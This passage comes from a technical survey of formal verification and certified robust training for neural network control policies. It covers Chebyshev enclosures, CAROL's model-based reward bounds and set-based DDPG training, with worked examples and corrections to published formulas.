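As in the scalar example above, the algorithm adds new symbols for the disturbance at every step. It then reduces the set to a fixed maximum number of symbols (200 in the experiments), so each step takes very little computation. For TORA with a ReLU policy, Trapiello and colleagues proved safety over 20 seconds in steps of 0.001 seconds. All 20,000 steps took 1.5 seconds to compute on a laptop.

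A double pendulum with a larger initial set was harder, because errors accumulated until the verdict was "unknown". Trapiello and colleagues split the initial set, using the labels to decide where. For each initial symbol, they compared the length of its generator at the end with its length at the start, then halved the range of the symbol with the greatest relative influence. The proof needed 19 splits and took 5.12 seconds in total.

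Polynotopes extend the idea to polynomials of labelled symbols, so they can describe curved sets. For a ReLU with inputs in [−1, 1], Trapiello and colleagues use the closer parabola from the previous section, 0.5x² + 0.5x + 0.0625. They prove that the error is at most three eighths of the straight band's error if neither input limit is more than twice as large as the other. However, they tested polynotopes only on networks in isolation. All the closed-loop results above come from symbolic zonotopes, which use straight bands.

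### Why Taylor polynomials fail on wide sets

A Taylor polynomial is built from information at a single point but has to be accurate across the whole set. Xie and Alanwar show that for some common functions, this limits how wide the set can be, and that raising the degree does not remove the limit.

Their main example is the sigmoid gate

σ(x/τ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/τ)),

which controllers use to blend two modes of operation. Near 0 the gate selects one mode, and near 1 the other. The number τ, called the temperature, sets how gradual the change is, so a small τ gives a sharp gate.

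The function is smooth for every real x, but for complex numbers the denominator can be zero. The nearest such points, called poles, are x = ±iπτ. A Taylor series converges only inside a disc that contains no pole. For a set centred on m, the radius of this disc is

d = √(m² + π²τ²).

If the set extends further than d from its centre, raising the degree eventually makes the Taylor polynomial less accurate. This limit is smallest at the switching point, where the controller changes modes. With τ = 0.25, d is 0.79 for a set centred there and 2.15 for a set centred two units away.

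Chebyshev approximation instead fits the polynomial at points spread across the whole interval. It converges if some ellipse around the interval contains no pole, and the ellipse may be as thin as necessary. A pole away from the real line always leaves room for one. Wide sets still have a cost, because the required degree grows roughly in proportion to the width. For an interval of half-width w centred on the switching point, each additional degree reduces the error by a factor of about

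d/w + √(1 + d²/w²).

Xie and Alanwar compared the largest errors for an ordinary sigmoid (τ = 1) on [−4, 4], which extends beyond the limit of π. The table includes Bernstein polynomials, which POLAR uses.

| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 0.00000000006 |

A sigmoid's output lies between 0 and 1, so a verifier can always use those bounds instead of an enclosure with an error of 700. But the bounds share no factors with the state, so the analysis of the loop loses the dependency between state and output that made the enclosure tight.

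Xie and Alanwar's method changes only this approximation step. It replaces the function g with a Chebyshev polynomial q and a bound r on the error:

g(x) lies within ±r of q(x) for every x in the interval.

The method maps the polynomial zonotope through q exactly, apart from later order reduction, and adds r as a separate error term. It computes several valid bounds and uses the smallest as r.

### How much the change helps in a loop

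For a fair comparison, Xie and Alanwar ran Taylor and Chebyshev versions of the same program with the same set type, reduction and time steps. They enlarged the initial set until each version could no longer finish its proof. At degree 4, the Chebyshev version allowed the following increases in width:

| System | Chebyshev width divided by Taylor width |
|---|---|
| TORA with sigmoid or tanh policies | 1.25–1.67 |
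| Oscillator with rational damping | 1.11–1.22 |
| Oscillator with a sigmoid gate | 1.09–1.16 |
| Pendulum | 1.07–1.16 |
| Cruise control with a tanh policy | 1.05 |
| Planetary orbit | 1.02 |
| Systems with polynomial dynamics | 1.000 |

On TORA with the sigmoid policy, the Taylor version completed the calculation for initial boxes up to 76 times the published width, and the Chebyshev version up to 102 times. Doubling the Taylor degree to 8 did not help. The two versions differ little at first, but the gap grows as the sets repeatedly pass through the policy. At 82 times the published width, the enclosures stayed within 10 per cent of each other for five control periods. By the ninth, the Taylor enclosure was 3.6 times as wide as the Chebyshev one, and in the tenth it grew past the limit at which the program stops.

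These initial sets are far larger than the benchmark requires. At the published size, both versions prove the property, and their results agree to eight digits. The published safety condition also requires every coordinate to stay within ±2. Under this condition, the two versions can handle equally large initial sets, because the system's true motion sets the limit. The Chebyshev version has an advantage only when the allowed region is at least about twice as large.

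Switching from Taylor to Chebyshev enclosures changed two verdicts from "unknown" to "proved", one for each oscillator. The first oscillator has the damping term x₂/(1 + x₁²), whose poles lie at ±i. In the second, a gate with τ = 0.25 adjusts the damping. Both systems had to keep their coordinates within ±3.2 for 100 steps and finish within ±0.5, but the Taylor enclosures grew out of control at steps 17 and 21. Neither oscillator has a neural network policy, although the gate is a sigmoid like those in many networks.

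Splitting can make up for some of the difference between the Taylor and Chebyshev versions. On the oscillator with rational damping, the Taylor version covered an initial set near the Chebyshev version's limit after one split, but this took three runs instead of one. For larger sets, the Chebyshev version also had to split.

The Taylor version was a strong competitor. On the pendulum, it certified initial sets 1.4 to 2.2 times as large as those of TMJets, an existing tool, although TMJets proves a stronger property. In earlier experiments, Xie and Alanwar used looser error bounds for Taylor and found closed-loop advantages over it of 1.33 to 1.38. With tighter bounds, these fell to between 1.09 and 1.22.

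### Where Chebyshev polynomials do not help

If the dynamics are polynomial, a polynomial zonotope can be propagated through them without approximation, so Chebyshev polynomials have nothing to improve. In 280 paired runs on two such systems, the results with and without them were identical to the last bit.

Xie and Alanwar show that the gain in width is at most a factor of two for sines, cosines and exponentials, which have no poles. The planetary orbit has its singularity on the real line. Taylor polynomials have no fixed limit there, and the two versions were almost equal.

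ReLU networks do not benefit either. A ReLU has a corner and no poles, so the argument does not apply. The ratio was 1.000 for a ReLU policy in a closed loop and between 0.85 and 0.89 for single ReLU layers, where Chebyshev was slightly worse. Many policies therefore do not benefit, including all those in the first table of 2022 results.

Even for sigmoid gates, box wrapping becomes the main source of conservatism when the sets are wide. The program stores part of each set as a box, and wrapping the states in a new box at every step enlarges the set. In simulations of the gate system, the true states contracted to a point while both enclosures grew rapidly. A degree-4 Chebyshev approximation can have an error bound up to 16 times smaller than the Taylor approximation's, but most of the closed-loop gains stayed below a factor of 1.25. Xie and Alanwar had predicted that sharper gates would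 increase the advantage, but they did not in the closed loop. As the gates became sharper, the limit imposed by the boxes shrank almost as fast as the distance to the poles.

### Proofs about a discrete-time map

Xie and Alanwar's certificates apply to a discrete-time map. The map advances the system by one step with the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, a standard numerical formula, and applies the policy if there is one. The proof covers every state that this map can produce, but not the method's own error or the motion between steps, which the 2022 algorithm includes. The certificates also assume exact observations.

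Xie and Alanwar explain that adding a verified bound on the formula's error at each step would extend the proof to the continuous system at the sampling times, and that a further enclosure would cover the times in between. They left both out because the additions would be the same for Taylor and Chebyshev. This is reasonable for a comparison of the two, but anyone certifying a physical system would need both additions.

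Trapiello and colleagues approximated the continuous dynamics of TORA with the forward Euler method. One-second steps were too long, and the model became unstable and left its safe region after three seconds. With steps of 0.01 seconds, they proved the same policy safe for all 20 seconds. Runge–Kutta steps are much more accurate than Euler steps of the same length, but without a proved bound on their error, a certificate based on them applies only to the discretised model.

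## Certified lower bounds on reward from a learned model: CAROL

The closed-loop proofs in the previous sections start from known equations for the controlled system. In reinforcement learning, the environment is often a black box. An agent can try an action and record what happens, but a verifier cannot compute what the environment does to a whole set of states. CAROL (Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning) therefore learns a model of the environment and computes the certificate on that model. Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri present the method in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, which first appeared in 2023 and was published in 2024. Abstract interpretation means running a program on sets of values instead of single values.

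The certificate concerns total reward. Let R(π) be the expected total reward of policy π with exact observations, and R(π, ν) its expected total reward when an adversary ν chooses the observation errors. CAROL looks for the policy with the highest R(π) that also satisfies

R(π) − R(π, ν) < Δ for every ν that keeps each error within ε,

where the user chooses Δ. The adversary can act at every step, whereas CARRL's value bounds assume exact observations from the next step on.

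### Training with a worst-case penalty

CAROL extends model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which trains a policy largely on simulated experience from a learned model. Training repeats five steps:

1. Fit the model, a neural network, to the transitions recorded in the environment so far.
2. Run the policy in the model and in the environment to collect more data.
3. Start from a recorded state, run the policy on the model with exact observations, and add up the reward. Call this R₀.
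4. Repeat the run with sets of states, and compute a lower bound Rₘᵢₙ on the reward under any allowed errors.
5. Change the policy's weights to reduce the ordinary training loss plus λ(R₀ − Rₘᵢₙ − Δ).

The weight λ increases while the gap R₀ − Rₘᵢₙ is larger than Δ and decreases while the gap is smaller, but it never drops below zero. The fourth step is differentiable, so gradient descent can reduce the gap directly.

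Yang and colleagues prove that an exact solution of this constrained problem passes the robustness check if some policy can pass it. Gradient descent may not find an exact solution, so the verifier still has to check the final policy. In the experiments, the third and fourth steps cover only one time step. Training therefore penalises the immediate loss of reward, and any guarantee for a longer run comes from the check after training.

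### A run with sets of states

At each time step, the verifier enlarges the current set of states by ε to get the possible observations and passes them through the policy. It then passes the states and actions through the model and enlarges the predicted next states and rewards by m, a bound on the model's error. Finally, it adds the lowest possible reward to the total.

The environment may also be random. The verifier first draws the random noise for the whole run, then finds the worst case for that draw, and averages the results over many draws and starting states. The noise distribution must not depend on the state or the action. The bound is conservative because it also covers an adversary who knows the noise in advance.

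In an example from the paper, the state s starts at 1. Taking action a gives a reward of s + a and a next state of s + a + e, where e is noise with mean zero. The policy returns its observation as the action, and ε is 0.5.

| Step | State | Observation and action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | [0.5, 1.5] | [1.5, 2.5] |
| 2 | [1.5, 2.5] + e | [1, 3] + e | [2.5, 5.5] + 2e |

The total lies in [4, 8] + 2e, so the certified expected reward is 4, compared with 6 for exact observations. An adversary can reach this bound by making both readings 0.5 too low. If the model could be wrong by 0.1 in each predicted state and reward, the bound would drop to 3.6.

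### Why CAROL uses boxes

CAROL's sets are boxes, each stored as a centre c and a vector of half-widths w. Multiplying by a matrix M gives a box with centre Mc and half-widths |M|w, where |M| contains the absolute values of M's entries. Applying a ReLU to a box's lower and upper limits gives the limits of the new box. These calculations make a training step take about twice as long as in MBPO.

The box bound was exact in the example because the states, actions and rewards all rise together. It is looser for a policy that corrects deviations, because boxes don't track how the action depends on the state. If the action is −o instead of o, the total reward is at least −1. A zonotope would return this bound, but boxes give −2.

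Training needs a fresh bound for every policy update, and the runs lasted 500,000 to 900,000 steps, so boxes, which are quick to compute, save a great deal of time. Yang and colleagues add that tighter sets such as zonotopes and polyhedra may not be differentiable. Wendl and colleagues later trained with zonotopes and computed a verified return from known dynamics. Boxes also suit training because the penalty depends on the computed gap, which includes the conservatism of the boxes, so gradient descent favours policies for which boxes are reasonably accurate.

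The final check runs far less often, so it can use a slower method. Yang and colleagues use CROWN, which bounds each neuron's output between two lines, much as CARRL does.

### The reward bound with model error

Let R be the expected total reward over T steps under the worst allowed adversary. The verifier samples N runs and computes a lower bound for each. These bounds have average R̂ and variance V. The theorem makes the following assumptions:

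- The true next state is a fixed function of the state and action plus Gaussian noise, which is independent across coordinates and has the same distribution everywhere. The model has the same form.
- At each step, the model's error is at most m with probability at least 1 − p, and it never exceeds some larger number D.
- The model, the policy and the reward change at limited rates as their inputs change. These rates, called Lipschitz constants, are L, K and G.

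Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≥ R̂ − √(V/(δN)) − (1 − (1 − p)ᵀ) · C.

The first correction accounts for sampling. With the 25 runs used in the experiments and 95 per cent confidence, it equals 0.89 standard deviations of the sampled bounds.

Model error enters twice. Errors up to m are already included in R̂, because the verifier enlarged every prediction by m. The second correction covers runs in which the error exceeds m at some step. If p is 0.1 and the steps are independent, this happens in 65 per cent of 10-step runs and 88 per cent of 20-step runs. The correction therefore depends heavily on C:

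C = G(1 + K) · D · (qᵀ + (1 − q)T − 1)/(1 − q)², with q = LK.

The number q describes how much a state error grows from one step to the next. Over 10 steps, the fraction is 16 for q = 0.5 but 1,013 for q = 2. If errors grow this fast, the theorem guarantees very little unless p or D is tiny.

The published value of q is also too small. The next state depends on the current state both directly and through the action, but LK includes only the dependence through the action. If a policy always returns the same action, K is 0 and the formula gives no growth in error, yet under the model s′ = 2s every error doubles at each step. Replacing LK with L(1 + K) fixes this part of the proof.

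For deterministic environments with discrete states and actions, the paper proves a simpler version in which C is T times the range of possible rewards. If each of 10 rewards lies between 0 and 1 and p is 0.1, the correction is 6.5 out of a maximum total reward of 10. Reducing p to 0.01 lowers the correction to just under 1.

### Results on four simulated robots

Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on four walking or running robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. They trained with ε = 0.075 for Hopper and HalfCheetah and ε = 0.05 for the other two. The main certificates use a much smaller ε of 1/255 (about 0.004) because the enclosures grow at every step.

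The baselines were MBPO without the penalty and two robust training methods that consider one step at a time. SA-PPO limits how much an observation error can change the action, and RADIAL-PPO limits how much it can increase the training loss.

The paper gives the certified rewards only as bar charts of R̂/T. The code repository, *CAROL*, contains an example Hopper policy and a script for recomputing its bounds. CAROL's policies had better certified rewards than the baselines, some of which had no finite bound. But the bounds weakened as the horizon grew, and were no longer good at 10 steps for Ant and 20 for HalfCheetah, while an episode in these environments can last 1,000 steps. Yang and colleagues describe the guarantee as covering whole episodes, which is true of the definition but not of these certificates.

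The next table shows average total rewards over 100 full episodes, first with exact observations and then under an attack designed to change the policy's action as much as possible. The attack uses the larger training values of ε.

| Robot | MBPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | CAROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,246 / 2,874 | 3,424 / 3,214 | 3,547 / 3,100 | 3,290 / 3,201 |
| Ant | 4,052 / 406 | 5,369 / 5,327 | 4,694 / 4,479 | 5,697 / 5,362 |
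| HalfCheetah | 7,706 / 2,315 | 3,194 / 3,232 | 3,687 / 3,410 | 5,822 / 3,962 |
| Walker2d | 3,816 / 3,617 | 4,272 / 4,444 | 2,935 / 3,023 | 3,784 / 3,774 |

Under attack, MBPO lost 90 per cent of its reward on Ant, while CAROL lost only 6 per cent. CAROL has the highest attacked score on Ant and HalfCheetah, but its 35-point lead over SA-PPO on Ant is smaller than the standard deviations of 243 and 113. On Walker2d, SA-PPO was clearly better. These scores come from one kind of attack, so a stronger one could lower them.

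### How far the learned model can be trusted

A bound computed on the model holds in the environment only if m covers the model's errors. The first version of the paper, *Policy Optimization with Robustness Certificates*, set m to zero in all certified results. For the published version, Yang and colleagues estimated m by running random policies in the environment, comparing the outcomes with the model's predictions, and choosing m so that 90 per cent of the errors fell below it.

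This is a real improvement, but the estimate comes from states reached by a random policy, which makes a Hopper fall over quickly. A trained policy keeps it moving, and the model may be less accurate in the states it then reaches. The theorem needs an error bound that holds for all states and actions, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge is very difficult to measure. The bar charts also show R̂ without the theorem's two corrections. With p = 0.1, the omitted model term could be large.

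Two of the paper's tests give the bounds some support. In the examples shown for the first, the computed bound stayed below the reward under attack from the same starting state. A valid bound must pass this test, but an invalid one could also pass if the attack was weak. The second test was for whether a policy might be exploiting flaws in the model it was trained with. Yang and colleagues trained five separate models on data from random policies and certified CAROL's policies on those, and the bounds were only slightly worse.

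They also recomputed the results with m = 0. The certified rewards rose, and Walker2d kept reasonable bounds over longer horizons, but the general ranking of the methods hardly changed. The comparison between methods is therefore more reliable than the certified rewards.

More data from the same states would not solve this problem. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a fixed sequence of actions that passes through a region without data. Two systems can match on every measurement and still differ in that region, with one moving a coordinate up by some amount and the other moving it down by the same amount. A sound enclosure must contain both outcomes. Because the amount can be arbitrarily large, no finite enclosure is sound for every system that fits the data. Any useful certificate must therefore assume something about the model's error in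 regions without data.

The theorem concerns guarantees without a failure probability, so it does not apply directly to CAROL. But the same construction shows why sampled errors cannot establish CAROL's assumption for unvisited states. Huang and colleagues make their own assumption explicit by having the user specify how fast the error can change. If the measured error at one state is 0.02 and the error changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, the error at a distance of 0.1 lies between −0.03 and 0.07. Measurements can refute the assumed rate but cannot confirm it. Where the data are too sparse, the method issues no certificate.

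Some certificates provably remain valid on the true system if the model error is small enough. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) uses a function of the state whose expected value falls by at least a fixed margin at each step under the learned model. An error in the transition probabilities changes this expected value by a limited amount. If that amount is smaller than the margin, the certificate also holds for the true system.

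Another option is to measure the error on runs of the policy being certified. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) does this with conformal prediction, which uses a high quantile of the errors on held-out runs as the error bound for a new run. New runs must start from the same distribution of states, but the method needs no assumption about the dynamics elsewhere. On cart-pole, it gave useful guarantees for at least 50 steps, while none of the five baselines did beyond 20. It bounds the probability of staying safe, not the reward, and assumes exact observations. With 2,000 test states and the chosen confidence settings, it cannot certify a probability above 83 per cent, even if every test state passes.

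Randomised smoothing does not use a learned model. It adds Gaussian noise to every observation and estimates a bound on total reward from sampled runs, so the certificate applies to the policy with the added noise. In the formulation by Li and colleagues, the adversary has one perturbation budget for the whole episode, whereas CAROL allows an error of up to ε in every coordinate at every step. If that budget limits the Euclidean length of all errors combined, it would have to be 100ε to cover CAROL's adversary over 1,000 steps with 10 coordinates each.

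## Training a policy on whole sets of observations

CAROL trains a policy by penalising the reward it could lose, which it computes using boxes on a learned model. Wendl and colleagues instead penalise the size of the set of actions that observation error can cause. Their training uses zonotopes and needs no model of the system, but verifying the policy afterwards requires one.

Splitting sets or using a tighter set type can resolve some "unknown" verdicts for a policy that is already trained. Training on sets changes the policy so that even simple enclosures become small.

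The idea comes from image classification. In *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) trained classifiers so that a fast verifier could prove them robust without splitting. Wendl and colleagues extended it to reinforcement learning the same year, and the final version of their paper appeared in 2026.

### Actor and critic

Wendl and colleagues build on deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard algorithm for tasks with continuous actions, such as motor forces. DDPG trains an actor network μ, which is the policy, and a critic network Q(s, a). Like the network in CARRL, the critic estimates action values, but its estimates are for the case where the actor chooses every later action. A DQN agent can compare the values of all its actions, but a continuous range contains infinitely many, so DDPG trains the actor to output a good action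 directly.

While the agent acts, the algorithm adds random noise to its actions to explore alternatives. It stores each state, action, reward and next state in a memory called the replay buffer. After every step, it draws a batch of stored transitions and makes two updates:

1. The critic's target is y = r + γQ(s′, μ(s′)), which is the observed reward plus the estimated value of what follows. The update reduces ½(Q(s, a) − y)².
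2. The actor's weights move in the direction that increases Q(s, μ(s)).

Neither update considers what the actor would do at a slightly different observation. Two almost identical observations can therefore lead to very different actions.

### From one state to a set of actions

The set-based version replaces each state s with the box of observations that ε allows, which is a zonotope with centre s and one generator of length ε for each coordinate. The algorithm passes this set through the actor, using a sloping band for each neuron, to get a zonotope of actions with centre c and generators G. In the navigation task, the actor has 4 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 2 outputs, so the action set can have up to 4 + 64 + 32 + 2 = 102 generators.

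Training repeats this calculation for every state in every batch, so it has to be fast. Koller and colleagues approximate the activation function with a line that has the slope of the chord between the function's values at l and u. A formula then gives the few points where the largest errors can occur, without the sampling that the polynomial zonotope method needs. For tanh on [−1, 1], the slope is 0.76 and the error is at most 0.082, compared with 0.342 for the older zonotope enclosure.

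During training, the environment receives the centre of the action set plus the exploration noise. This centre can differ from the action that the actor returns for s. For example, a ReLU neuron with inputs in [−1, 1] returns 0 at the midpoint, but its enclosure has centre 0.25. Wendl and colleagues prove that the centre equals the neuron's average output if the input is spread evenly over its interval. The difference between the two actions approaches zero as the sets shrink.

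### A loss with two terms

The set-based loss for the critic is

½(c − y)² + (η/ε) · ln(width),

where c is the centre of the critic's output set and the width is twice the sum of the generators' absolute values. The first term is the usual accuracy loss, applied to the centre. The second penalises large sets, and η sets its weight. For the actor, the algorithm increases the critic's value at the centre of the action set and subtracts a similar penalty, with one logarithm for each action coordinate.

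Wendl and colleagues derive the logarithm from a probability argument. If a value is equally likely to lie anywhere in an interval, its probability density is 1/width, and the negative logarithm of that density is ln(width). Halving the width therefore always lowers the penalty by about 0.69, whether the width falls from 2 to 1 or from 0.02 to 0.01.

The logarithm also has no lower limit. A policy that ignored its observations would have an action set of width zero and a penalty of minus infinity, so minimizing the size penalty alone would produce a useless policy. The accuracy term has to prevent this, but a large η can outweigh it. In the experiments, very large values of η slowed or prevented convergence.

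Dividing by ε makes sense for the classifiers of Koller and colleagues because their penalty is a kind of radius, and the ratio of output radius to input radius stays comparable when ε changes. With a logarithmic penalty, the gradient for a linear policy already doesn't depend on ε, so the division makes the penalty ten times stronger when ε is ten times smaller. The published comparisons all use a training ε of 0.1, so this does not affect them, but anyone training with a different ε would probably have to adjust η.

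### One update by hand

The linear policy from the first section, u = −0.5 o₁ − 0.2 o₂, shows how the two terms interact. At the state (1, 0) with ε = 0.1, its action set has centre −0.5 and generators −0.05 and −0.02, so its width is 0.14. Suppose that lowering the action by one unit would raise the critic's estimate by 2, and that η/ε is 1, as it is for the actor in the experiments.

| Weight | Change favoured by the critic | Change favoured by the size penalty | Sum |
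|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −2 | +1.43 | −0.57 |
| −0.2 | 0 | +1.43 | +1.43 |

The critic contributes its slope, −2, times the observation, which is 1 in the first coordinate and 0 in the second. The size penalty is ln(0.2 · (|w₁| + |w₂|)), where w₁ and w₂ are the two weights. It falls at a rate of 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 as either weight moves towards zero.

With a step size of 0.01, the weights become −0.506 and −0.186. The first grows in magnitude because the benefit of a stronger action outweighs the added sensitivity. The second shrinks in magnitude because it contributes nothing to the action at this state but widens the set. The action moves from −0.5 to −0.506, and the width falls from 0.14 to 0.138.

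In a deeper network, the algorithm computes one gradient for the centre and one for each generator, and passes them backwards layer by layer. Koller and colleagues call the result a gradient set, because it assigns a different gradient to each point of the output set. The size penalty pulls every point towards the centre. For a layer with input centre c and input generators G, the gradient of the weight matrix is

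c′cᵀ + G′Gᵀ,

where c′ and G′ are the gradients for the centre and generators of the layer's output. In the example, the penalty gives −1/0.07 = −14.3 for each output generator. Multiplying by the input generators of 0.1 gives −1.43, so a step against the gradient adds the +1.43 in the table.

At an activation function, the band's slope and error also depend on the set entering the neuron, so the backward pass has to differentiate them too. Training therefore reduces conservatism as well as sensitivity. A neuron whose input range contains zero adds a generator, which increases the penalty. Training can lower the penalty by narrowing that range or by moving it to one side of zero, where the enclosure is exact.

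Earlier robust training methods also computed output sets, but they reduced each set to a single worst case and used only its gradient. Interval bound propagation, for example, encloses the output in a box and trains on its worst corner. According to Koller and colleagues, the large approximation errors of these boxes can restrict the network so much that it performs poorly.

### Sets in one network or both

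Wendl and colleagues test two variants. In SA-PC, only the actor processes sets, while the critic is trained on single points. In SA-SC, the action set continues through the critic, which returns a set of values. The actor's penalty then becomes

ω · ln(width of the action set) + (1 − ω) · ln(width of the critic's output set),

with ω between 0 and 1. Setting ω = 1 removes the critic's set and gives SA-PC.

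The critic's set seems to have an advantage over the width of the action set, which counts every change in the action as equally bad, even one that barely affects the reward. The critic can, in principle, distinguish a steering error beside an obstacle from one in open space.

However, the published construction does not quite represent sensor error, because it gives the critic each possible observation as if it were the true state, along with the action the actor takes for it. A real sensor error changes the action but not the state. Suppose the critic computes Q = −2s + a, and an observation that is 0.1 too high raises the action by 0.2. With a real sensor error, the value would shift by 0.2. In the published construction, the state input also rises by 0.1, which cancels the effect of the action and leaves the critic's output set with no width. The penalty would therefore favour a policy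 that reacts strongly to its observation.

This might help explain why, in the 2024 version of the paper, agents trained with ω = 0 lost performance faster as the perturbation grew than those trained with ω = 0.5, which behaved much like SA-PC.

### Four tasks and a verified return

The main experiments cover four simulated control tasks. The reward in each is the negative weighted distance from a goal, and the navigation task subtracts another 1 while the robot is inside an obstacle.

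| Task | State variables | Duration | Reward weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1D quadrotor | 2 | 3 s | altitude 1, vertical speed 0.01 |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 3 s | angle 1, angular velocity 0.01 |
| Navigation | 4 | 8 s | both position coordinates 1 |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 3 s | horizontal position and altitude 1, both speeds 0.01 |

The actor and critic each have two hidden ReLU layers, with 64 and 32 neurons, and the actor ends in a tanh layer. The researchers trained for 2,000 episodes with ε = 0.1, using five random seeds. They compared the results with standard DDPG and several methods that train on perturbed observations.

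Their main measure is the verified return from a given starting state. The verifier adds a new observation error of up to ε at every control step and uses CORA to compute the reachable set at each time. It then adds up the worst possible reward from each set. The resulting bound is conservative even if the sets are exact, because the worst states at different times may belong to different trajectories.

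A small example compares a fast policy with a cautious one by their verified returns. The system is s′ = s + u and starts at s = 1. The reward is −|s| after each of three steps, with no discounting. The fast policy is u = −0.5o and the cautious one is u = −0.2o, where o is the observation.

| Error bound ε | Fast policy | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.88 | −1.95 |
| 0.1 | −1.09 | −2.06 |
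| 1 | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| 2 | −5.13 | −4.05 |

The fast policy is better for small errors because it reaches the goal sooner, but once ε exceeds 1, the cautious policy is better because it reacts less to false readings. Set-based training makes a similar trade-off in the experiments.

### An error in the printed formula

The sum of worst rewards is a valid lower bound, but the formula printed for computing it is not always valid. For a reachable set with centre c and a goal s*, the largest weighted distance is at most the weighted distance of the centre plus a term for the spread of the set. With two weighted coordinates, a single generator (g₁, g₂) should add

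w₁|g₁| + w₂|g₂|,

but the paper takes the width of the weighted sum of the coordinates, so the generator adds only

|w₁g₁ + w₂g₂|.

The two contributions can cancel in the printed formula. Suppose the set is centred on the goal, both weights are 1, and the only generator is (1, −1). The robot can then be anywhere on the line from (−1, 1) to (1, −1), and its distance from the goal at either end is 2. The printed formula gives 0, so the supposed lower bound on the reward would be too high by 2. Adding the weighted widths gives the correct value of 2. This sum can overestimate the distance but never underestimates it.

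The effect depends on the reward weights. On the 1D quadrotor and the pendulum, the second weight is 0.01, so the printed formula underestimates the spread by at most 1 per cent of the velocity's range. This hardly matters unless that range is very large.

The error could matter on the navigation task and the 2D quadrotor, where two position coordinates have weight 1. The printed formula is exact while both coordinates are certain to be above their goals, as at the start of the navigation task. It can fail when the set extends across the goal in a coordinate, or when the robot is above the goal in one coordinate and below it in the other. The formula also omits the navigation task's penalty for entering the obstacle. A valid bound would have to subtract this penalty whenever the reachable set overlaps the obstacle.

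The same spread term appears in the 2024 version. If the program follows the printed formula, the verified returns for these two tasks are not guaranteed lower bounds. Correcting the formula would not necessarily lower the set-trained agents' ranking, since agents with larger reachable sets have more spread that can cancel, but only a new calculation could settle this. The error does not affect the proofs that the robot avoids the obstacle, because they use the reachable sets directly.

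### Larger perturbations verified

In the experiments, CORA could verify the set-trained agents for perturbations up to 9 times as large as those it could verify for the other agents. As the perturbation grew, both set-based variants had higher verified returns than the other methods on all four tasks.

On the 1D quadrotor, the SA-PC agent's reachable set stayed small enough to prove that the vehicle stabilises even at a test ε of 0.15, which is larger than the perturbation used in training. This result is the clearest evidence that the training works, because the task has only two state variables and the formula error barely affects it.

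Wendl and colleagues also applied set-based training to TD3, a successor to DDPG that trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. The results on the 1D quadrotor were similar overall to those with DDPG, but SA-PC performed better at small perturbations.

### Why training against attacks did not help

Adversarial training replaces the exact observation with a harmful one that an attack has found. Two of the baselines, Naive and Grad, use the critic to search for such observations. Naive tries random perturbations, and Grad follows the gradient. A third baseline, MAD, looks for the observation that changes the action the most.

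On the 1D quadrotor, agents trained against the Naive and Grad attacks performed best under the attack used in their training. However, none of the three adversarial methods improved verified return over standard DDPG on any task. Wendl and colleagues conclude that adversarial training helps only against the attack used in training.

Verification gives a lower bound on the worst-case return, while an attack gives only an upper bound because it may have missed a more harmful perturbation. An adversarially trained agent may therefore have a low verified return either because some perturbation actually lowers its return that far or because the enclosures around its network are loose. The second explanation is plausible because adversarial training does nothing to keep the enclosures small.

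The distinction makes little practical difference to a user who needs a proof, since they cannot use an agent that no verifier can certify. But it matters for the general claim about adversarial training, which these experiments do not prove.

### Do the agents suit only one verifier?

The penalty uses the same kind of zonotope enclosure as CORA, which the same research group develops, so the training could produce policies that are easier to verify only with CORA. To test this, Wendl and colleagues tried to verify a standard and a set-trained navigation agent with three other tools. The table shows verification times in seconds, with a dash where the tool failed.

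| Agent | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 423.45 | 130.12 | – | – |
| Set-based | 1.99 | 20.65 | 4.49 | 1,903.24 |

All four tools verified the set-trained agent, while only two verified the standard one. CORA's verification time fell by a factor of 213 and CROWN-Reach's by a factor of 6. The training may therefore suit CORA especially well, but it also helps other tools.

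Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) state in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that JuliaReach encloses networks with zonotopes, so the paper is not quite right to describe the alternative tools as not relying on them. The report covers a competition that includes a standard and a set-trained navigation controller. CROWN-Reach is the more independent check because it bounds the network between linear functions and encloses the system's motion with Taylor models. The test covers only one task, so it does not show how large the benefit would be on others.

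### The price of smaller sets

SA-PC produces cautious policies. Its verified returns were the highest at large perturbations, but at small ones they could fall below those of standard training. On the 1D quadrotor, for instance, the policy flew more slowly and reached the goal later. Increasing the weight of the actor's penalty strengthened this trade-off. Intermediate values of ω recovered much of the performance at small perturbations while keeping the agent far more robust than the baselines.

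The weight of the critic's penalty also needs tuning. With a weight of 1, the critic's values varied too little across states, and training had trouble converging. A weight of 0.01 gave the best verified returns, and lower weights made them worse.

Training times were moderate for the small tasks. The table gives them in seconds per ten training episodes. The Hopper times were measured on a less powerful computer, so they are comparable only with one another.

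| Task | Standard | Grad | SA-PC | SA-SC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D quadrotor | 1.58 | 1.98 | 2.77 | 7.92 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1.82 | 2.02 | 2.87 | 7.66 |
| Navigation | 2.35 | 2.84 | 4.35 | 12.43 |
| Hopper | 44.70 | 69.97 | 343.56 | – |

SA-PC took less than twice as long as standard training on the first three tasks, and SA-SC took four to five times as long. On Hopper, SA-PC took 7.7 times as long, an increase the paper describes as moderate.

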